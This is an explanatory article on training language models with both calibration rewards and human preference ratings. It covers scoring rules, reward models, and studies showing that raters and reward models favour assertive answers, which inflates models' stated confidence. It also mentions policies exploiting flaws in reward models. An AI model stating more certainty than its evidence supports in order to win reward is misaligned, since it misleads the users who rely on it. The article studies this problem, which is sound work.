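# Combining calibration rewards with human preference ratings that favor assertive answers

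## The two training signals and how each is computed

After a large language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further with rewards. The model writes an answer, a procedure scores it, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two of these rewards affect how confident the model sounds. A calibration reward compares the model's stated confidence with what turned out to be true. A preference reward comes from people who read answers and pick the ones they like better. Developers have good reasons to want both, but if readers prefer answers that sound surer than the evidence supports, the two rewards push the model's stated confidence in opposite directions.

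Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain bill will become law before the end of the year. The model writes a page of argument about committee votes and party discipline, then puts the chance that the bill passes at 80%. Suppose also that 60% of similar claims, made on similar evidence, turn out right. The model's stated confidence, q, is then 80%, while the true chance, p, is 60%. The outcome, a, is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it does not. Resolution is the moment when the outcome becomes known, here December 31 at the latest. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain about a claim, even though the claim is either right or wrong and its "true chance" is in that sense 1 or 0. Treating p as the frequency among similar claims provides a value to compare the predictor's stated confidence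 with.

### Calibration, and three things called confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove right. A single bill cannot show it. If the model says 80% about a hundred bills and sixty of them pass, it is overconfident on that group by 20 percentage points. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Damani and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

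ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, of which 60 are correct, and 300 claims at 55% confidence, of which 165 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds a quarter of the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The ECE can therefore be low even when one bin is badly calibrated, and because the formula uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

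ECE also doesn't measure how informative a model's forecasts are. If 60% of all bills pass, a model that assigns every bill a 60% chance gets a perfect ECE of zero but gives no information about any particular bill. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use "sharpness" for how concentrated forecasts are, and hold that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. This is one reason to train on a score for each claim and keep ECE for evaluation.

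"Confidence" refers to three different things. The first is a number stated in the text, such as "80%". The second is the certainty expressed by the wording. "The bill will pass" is assertive, while "I think the bill will probably pass" contains two hedges, "I think" and "probably", which lower the expressed certainty. The third is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which doesn't appear in the text.

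A scoring rule needs a number, so anyone scoring a hedge must first convert it to a probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversions from a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Averages like these hide a lot of disagreement among readers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase conveyed. The average range for English phrases was 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages did. A hedge is therefore better treated as a range of probabilities that depends partly on the reader.

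Token probabilities are often a poor guide to truth, though they look more objective. They measure how likely the model is to write certain words at a certain place. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed across five open models and four question sets and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and also asked for a probability, although the answers were equally correct in both cases. Similarly, in the bill example, once a model had written a page in favor of passage, "will pass" would be the natural next phrase whatever the merits. Damani and colleagues saw this in reasoning models, which typically commit to an answer while still reasoning and so give its tokens an inflated probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty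 Like Human?* (2025) also notes that many closed models do not expose their token probabilities.

The three measures also disagree when compared directly. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst. When they removed the answer options and let models write freely, hedged wording was better calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. Both figures are very poor, and the models were small to medium (up to 32 billion parameters), so the ranking may not hold for the strongest current systems. The results do show that a finding about one kind of confidence can't be assumed to hold for another.

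An ordinary calibration reward measures the model's confidence only from the number it states, whereas human raters also see the wording around that number. A model could therefore state 60% confidence in prose that sounds certain without lowering its calibration reward.

### The calibration reward

A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty based on a stated confidence and the outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives an expected score at least as good as any other statement, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". He proposed the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome a, (q − a)², where lower is better.

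For the bill, a model that said 80% pays (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. With a true chance of 60%, the expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28.

Had the model said 60%, the expected penalty would have been

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 by which the model overstated. Algebra gives the same result for any p and q:

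p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is the penalty that remains even for an honest forecaster, because the bill's outcome is uncertain. The second term is the expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence other than its true chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this the miscalibration penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The Brier version squares the misstatement, so small misstatements reduce the expected reward very little. Overstating by 5 points reduces it by 0.0025, and overstating by 20 points reduces it by sixteen times as much.

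The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to I. J. Good in 1952, is the other common choice. Its penalty is −ln q if the claim is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The table gives both penalties for the bill at four levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier, bill passes | Brier, bill fails | Brier, expected | Logarithmic, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.754 |
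| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.778 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.392 | 1.848 |

Both expected penalties are lowest at 60%, as they should be. The Brier score gives 40% and 80% the same expected penalty, since each is 20 points off. The logarithmic score penalizes 80% more than 40% here, and its penalty rises without limit as a model approaches certainty about something false. The amount by which its expected penalty exceeds its minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, which matters when developers combine it with a reward for correct answers. Tan and colleagues describe a training scheme that clips the logarithmic score so that no single answer can bring an enormous penalty.

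A penalty can look reasonable without being proper. If the developers used the gap |q − a| without squaring it, the expected penalty for the bill would be 0.48 at 60%, 0.44 at 80% and 0.40 at 100%, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that a linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities is intuitively appealing but improper.

To turn either score into a training reward, developers reverse its sign, so that a smaller penalty means a larger reward. (Some definitions of the Brier score sum over both outcomes, passing and failing, which only doubles the Brier figures above.) The reward favors the honest number only on average. In the six cases out of ten where the bill passes, the 80% forecast scores better than the 60% forecast, with a penalty of 0.04 against 0.16. The 80% forecast scores worse overall because of the four cases where the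 bill fails, so training needs many resolved claims before the reward reliably favors the honest number.

### The preference reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions from examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards answers that a program can check, and the calibration reward is of this type. Preference training comes between these two, and Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

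*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT whose method later systems followed. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on answers that people had written. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is well above chance.

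People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. It is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a request and an answer and returns a single score, r. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, writes it as

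chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Imagine two versions of the argument about the bill, identical except that one ends with 60% and the other with 80%. If 65 raters in 100 chose the 80% version, a reward model that fitted this pair exactly would score it ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62 higher. That number is in units of log odds of being preferred. It has no natural exchange rate with the 0.04 that the Brier score charges for the same 20 points.

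The fitting procedure minimizes −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over pairs. This is the logarithmic score again, now applied to predicting which answer a rater will prefer. The truth of the answers affects the loss only to the extent that it influenced the rater. A reward model can therefore predict human choices very accurately, and even be well calibrated about them, while reproducing any preference for certainty in those choices.

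In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model toward higher scores. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln(new model's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability)

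If the new model has become ten times as likely to write some answer, the penalty is about 2.3β, where β is a setting that the developers choose. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, including how it states confidence, but does not move that confidence toward the true chance that an answer is correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights.

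### One signal needs the outcome

Lambert sums up an ordinary reward model with the question "How good is this whole answer?" and a model trained on outcomes with "Does this answer end up correct?" For the bill, a reader can answer the first question in March, but nobody can answer the second until the bill passes or the year ends. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, as when choosing the better of two poems. Much of the page about the bill, including its clarity and tone, is likewise a matter of judgment. The 80% at the end can eventually be checked against the outcome, but the rater gives a single verdict on the whole page.

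Instructions to raters can only partly close the gap. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to consider truthfulness, but prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. The contractors also flagged faults such as invented facts and harmful advice, but they had no field for recording whether an answer's confidence matched its evidence. It is hard to see how they could have judged that for a claim about the future.

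Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by computing the calibration reward on questions whose answers they already know, as Damani and colleagues did with factual questions and math problems. The preference ratings may then cover entirely different requests, but the two signals still interact because both train how the same model expresses itself. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a calibration reward on one set of factual questions also improved calibration on six other sets. A preference for assertive answers could plausibly spread in the same way. A rater who compares the two versions of the argument in March sees the same evidence followed by 60% in one and 80% in the other, and can't yet check which number is closer to the truth. If raters lean toward the more confident version, the reward model starts rewarding the extra 20 points immediately, but the Brier penalty for them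 can't be computed until the bill's outcome is known.

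## How raters and reward models score confident and hedged answers

People who rate written answers tend to score hedged ones lower, and reward models often do so more consistently. The effect is small in ordinary preference data but large in some tests, and some AI judges tend to favor hedged answers. Most of this research either compares hedged wording, such as "I think", with flat statements or counts how often such wording appears. Few studies have varied a stated probability.

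### Raters miss more errors in assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests began with an instruction that the raters never saw, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Three separate groups of crowdworkers then judged 1,500 answers. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5, the second marked errors, and the third scored how assertive and persuasive each answer was.

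Assertiveness and quality were positively correlated (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which. The cautious instruction also changed what the answers contained. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model given that instruction wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Under the assertive instruction, the same model gave a sloe gin recipe. A reader who wants sloe gin has good reason to prefer the recipe, whatever its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

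The counts of factual errors are stronger evidence. For these counts, the researchers left out refusals and personally checked a subset of 300 examples to estimate the true error rate.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

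The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers but only about one eleventh of it for assertive ones, even though the crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, and a check by outsiders would be better evidence. Still, the bias would have to be very large to produce a gap of 22 points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones. The cautious answers seem to have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

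Raters may skip checking facts because it takes a search, whereas they can spot a refusal at a glance. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and that a factual error lowered the overall score far less than a refusal did. Raters also reported more factual errors when the researchers deliberately showed an answer under the wrong request, which doesn't make the answer any less true. Their general impression of an answer's quality seems to affect how they judge its facts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators may rely on superficial features.

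Tone may matter even more for a forecast like the one about the bill, whose outcome raters can't look up, though the experiment didn't include forecasts.

### Voters penalize hedges without rewarding emphasis

An instruction to sound uncertain produces a stronger contrast in tone than raters usually see. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) counted hedges and expressions of certainty in four existing preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic expressions, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%).

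In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, people relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones, so a plain sentence probably sounds confident enough already. This evidence suggests that raters would prefer "The bill will pass" to "The bill will probably pass", and would not prefer "The bill will certainly pass" to the plain version.

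*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* supports the finding without starting from a list of hedges. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's representation of a text into separate features that people can name, to find what raters favor in six widely studied datasets. Five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable preference, and a dislike of uncertainty is among the concepts found. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use the same technique and also examine which preferences a dataset can measure. This limits what can be learned about hedging, because if only about one answer in twenty contains a hedge, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, most pairs provide no evidence of how raters treat hedges.

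Votes from ordinary users show a similar pattern. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on users' votes between pairs of answers. An AI annotator marked which answer in each pair made more confident statements, if either did. The researchers compared these marks with the votes using a measure they call strength:

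strength = Cohen's kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the annotator judges one answer more confident in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the voters chose that answer in 300 of the 500. Observed agreement is 60% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. Relevance is 0.50, so strength is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The more confident answer won 300 times and lost 200 times in the 1,000 pairs, so a strength of 0.10 means ten more wins than losses per 100 pairs.

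Findeis and colleagues measured a preference strength of 0.10 for confident statements and −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. Factual correctness, as judged by the AI annotator, scored 0.11, so voters favored confidence about as strongly as apparent correctness. The preference for confidence was similar in PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics.

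The researchers stress that these are correlations. A more confident answer may also be longer, better organized or more often right, and a voter may have chosen it for any of those reasons. Measurable features also leave much of the choice unexplained. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reached only about 66% accuracy when it predicted people's picks from length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and AI-judged quality scores. Some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement between people, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

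### Reward models

A reward model can turn a slight human tendency into a nearly consistent one. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose training data included the four datasets above. They used it to score 30 common ways to begin a reply to questions about the capitals of countries. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

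In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one, which is far higher than anything in the human data. Part of the difference comes from the test, because the replies were so short that the hedge made up most of the text. In a later test with different questions, the same reward model had a much less extreme preference, and scored hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones in 27% to 39% of cases.

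That later test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who examined this older model and four newer ones. They took multiple-choice questions on school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version was "The answer is" followed by the answer. The hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should score the four combinations in this order:

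right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Overall, all five models broke the last part of this order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The bias was strongest in mathematics, where the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. In the one individual result that went the other way, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on general-knowledge questions from the PlausibleQA dataset.

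Hedging also led the models to score wrong answers above right ones. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, fell by 27.1 points, so a model can rank well overall and still have this problem. In mathematics, it scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The older OpenAssistant model fell by only 9.4 points, but its accuracy was already low on some of these tasks.

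These results concern one fairly strong hedge attached to very short answers. In a page-long argument about a bill, the same phrase would be a much smaller part of the text the reward model scores.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts a request and an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state h, and computes the reward from that list. The researchers collected the states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents hedging. They then changed every state as follows:

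h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the state lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. If p · h is 4, α = 0.5 leaves 2, α = 1 leaves 0, and α = 1.5 leaves −2, which reverses the component. The reward model then scores h′ in the usual way.

With α = 1, the average loss of accuracy on hedged right answers almost disappeared. Depending on the model, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The repair changed which answer a reward model favored in 257 cases on that test. GPT-5.1 rated the newly favored answers as more uncertain than the previously favored ones, at 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale.

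The repair also revealed a difference that the penalty had hidden. The reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B favored directness more on questions where it had the right answer. Before the repair, it scored the direct version of a right answer higher than the hedged version 99.8% of the time on academic questions that it had ranked correctly, and 98.7% of the time on those it had ranked wrongly. Afterwards the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%, which is a larger gap but still far from ideal.

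Fein and colleagues adapted a second test from Leng and colleagues. They added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. High confidence should earn the most on questions that the reward model gets right. The table gives the correlation between the favored label and correctness. For this test, the researchers fitted new directions to the three labels.

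| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant (older) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Those two had started with the highest correlations, so their preference for the "high" label carried some information about which answers were right, and removing all of that preference removed the information too. At α = 1.5, the four newer models had almost no correlation left. A developer would therefore need to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

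### Judges that favor hedged text

Developers often use language models in place of people to label preference pairs, and these judges don't always penalize hedges as people do. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers to questions about images without changing their claims. For example, they changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Scores from all three AI judges rose, from 2.38 to 2.58 for Gemini-3.8-Flash, from 2.19 to 2.35 for Claude Opus 5, and from 2.13 to 2.29 for GPT-5.5.

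The researchers added hedges and stock openings together, so the experiment can't show how much the hedges alone contributed. Other evidence suggests that hedges do play a role. In a set of preference pairs that AI judges had labeled, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, a model used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before.

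Liang and colleagues treat the increase as a bias toward style, which it is for true claims. But the judges had flagged between 54 and 61 of the 96 original answers as containing hallucinations (things that were not in the image). In Fein and colleagues' ordering, a hedged false claim should score higher than a direct one, so some of the increase may have been deserved. Checking this would require separate scores for the true and false answers.

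Training can also produce too much hedging when the reward mainly punishes errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write detailed image captions, in which an AI judge checks individual claims against the image. A model could lower its error count by writing "possibly", "might be" or "A or B". The judge's instructions therefore count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. The developers also multiply the reward by

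exp(−c × max(0, number of vague phrases − free allowance)),

where c sets the severity. With an illustrative c of 0.1 and an allowance of two, a caption with seven vague phrases would keep 61% of its reward. The allowance grows with the length of the caption, so that occasional doubt costs nothing.

The instructions to a judge matter. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and to give credit for precise statements of doubt. This is much closer to the aim of a calibration reward than a general question about quality is. But it only works if the judge can determine whether the answer is correct, so it can't help with forecasts.

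### Whether people dislike uncertain advice as such

Psychologists studied the same preference before language models existed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Their participants compared financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise, and tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme estimates, even though that adviser was overconfident.

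Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated an adviser's manner from the content of the advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

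"I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" makes the speaker sound unsure, which Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked. "The chance that the bill passes is 60%" states uncertainty confidently. Raters may penalize it much less than the results for hedges suggest, so a model that states its uncertainty as a plain number might avoid part of the conflict between the two rewards. Price and Stone's result is a reason for caution, since their participants chose between two sets of probabilities and still leaned toward the more extreme ones. The choice between the 60% and 80% versions of the argument is closer to the one their participants faced.

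### When favoring confidence is reasonable

Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine language models with many different prompts, and found that answers expressing certainty were right 53% of the time, against 32% for hedged answers. Guessing would give 25%. If a rater who can't check the facts sees one answer of each kind, and the two are independent, the chance that only the confident answer is right is 0.53 × 0.68 = 36%, and the chance that only the hedged one is right is 0.47 × 0.32 = 15%. So when exactly one is right, it is the confident one about 71% of the time. A rater who leans toward confidence is therefore using real evidence, though the true advantage on a single question may be smaller, because models probably hedge more on hard questions.

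Definite answers are also more useful when they are justified. A forecaster who can honestly say 95% tells the reader more than one who can only say 60%, and a preference for definite answers could encourage a model to look for better evidence.

Neither reason applies to the 60% and 80% versions of the argument about the bill, because both versions rest on the same evidence. The habit of trusting confidence also becomes less reliable once developers train models on it. Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy only while a model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right, and a model can earn a reward for confidence just as easily with a wrong answer.

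## What preference training does to calibration

Preference training tends to raise a language model's confidence. Its effect on measured calibration varies because it often changes the model's accuracy too. Training that rewards only correctness also produces overconfidence, so raters' preference for assertive answers can explain only part of the problem.

### The GPT-4 plot

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often options with similar probabilities were correct. Before post-training (everything after the model has learned to predict text), the two generally matched. Afterwards they matched much less well, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The same post-training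 greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a model can improve on a test of truthfulness while its probabilities become less reliable.

OpenAI's post-training combined preference training with extra fine-tuning examples and separate rewards for handling dangerous requests, and the plot can't show which of these made calibration worse. The plot also measures only the probability the model assigns to each answer option, which can differ from the probability it would state. Suppose the evidence gives option A an 80% chance and option B 20%. An assistant that can reply with only one letter should choose A every time. Its probability for the letter A then approaches 100%, and a plot like OpenAI's shows it as overconfident by 20 points, even though the same model might still say 80% if asked for a number.

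Research on stated numbers has given mixed results. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), work from 2023 found that post-trained models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities, while work from 2024 found that the stated numbers were prone to overconfidence too. GPT-4's stated forecasts were overconfident in a test described in *are language models good at making predictions*. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. This is very close to the bill example, where the model says 80% and the true chance is 60%. But the test didn't include the pre-trained version of GPT-4 for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

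### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked in the reward models for the cause of overconfidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores ran from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

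They tested two models. One was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model for use with PPO. The other was Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO, which can also act as a reward model. Its implied reward for an answer is

β × ln(DPO model's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability of the answer).

On the original pairs, without confidence scores, both models usually rated the preferred answer higher. Leng and colleagues then compared two identical copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Both models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, both for preferred answers, where this may be appropriate, and for rejected ones. When the researchers put low confidence scores on the preferred answers and high scores on the rejected ones, the models rated the rejected answers higher far more often than they had without the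 scores.

Because the answers were identical, differences in length, organization or correctness can't explain this result, though they could in the studies of voters. But Leng and colleagues counted how often the high score won, not by how much, so their test shows the direction of the pull on stated confidence but not its strength. The high and low scores were also at least four points apart on the ten-point scale, while the two versions of the argument about the bill, at 60% and 80%, differ by the equivalent of only two points.

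The origin of the bias isn't obvious. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contain stated confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the models much about them directly. The models may have generalized from a dislike of hedged wording, like the one Fein and colleagues measured, or associated high confidence scores with good answers.

### Stated confidence before and after preference training

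To test whether training passes on a reward model's bias, Leng and colleagues first compared existing models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave a fairly wide range of scores, while versions also trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near 10.

They then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B themselves and tested them on six question sets. PPO had mixed effects on ECE compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, although they summarize the result as an increase. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, with and without written reasoning). For Mistral-7B answering directly, it rose on five of the six sets, each time by less than 2 points. The table shows some of the results for direct answers.

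| Model and questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA | Supervised only | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.926 |
| | PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.937 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.997 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K (school math) | Supervised only | 0.122 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| | PPO | 0.110 | 0.884 | 0.994 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
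| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | Supervised only | 0.774 | 0.163 | 0.937 |
| | PPO | 0.775 | 0.177 | 0.952 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 0.776 | 0.177 | 0.953 |

The last column helps explain the pattern. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. (If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is somewhat too high.) By this estimate, PPO raised Llama3-8B's average confidence on CommonsenseQA from 92.6% to 93.7%. ECE still fell because accuracy rose by more, from 71.8% to 76.4%. The pattern is even clearer when Llama3-8B solves GSM8K problems with written reasoning. Its estimated average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, but its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

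The same sum rises in all twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B and in all six for Mistral-7B when it answers directly, but never by more than 2.3 points. Ordinary preference training therefore seems to have raised stated confidence consistently but slightly. It could not have raised it much more, because the models already stated very high confidence after supervised fine-tuning.

The rows labeled "PPO with confidence requests" are more worrying. In ordinary PPO training, nobody asked the model for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could have little effect. In this variant, Leng and colleagues kept the biased reward model but added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama3-8B's estimated average confidence was then at least 98.8% on all six question sets when it answered directly. On TruthfulQA, its ECE rose from 0.461 after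 supervised fine-tuning to 0.548, although its accuracy improved by 3 points.

The scores also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Llama3-8B's values were already low before training with confidence requests, at 0.518 to 0.607, and were 0.498 to 0.525 afterward. Mistral-7B's values changed less.

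This variant most closely resembles the situation of a developer who wants to use a calibration reward and so has to ask the model for its confidence during training. If a biased reward model scores the same answers, the stated confidence can directly affect its scores. Leng and colleagues prevented this either by retraining the reward model or by adjusting its scores during PPO.

### Token probabilities in open models

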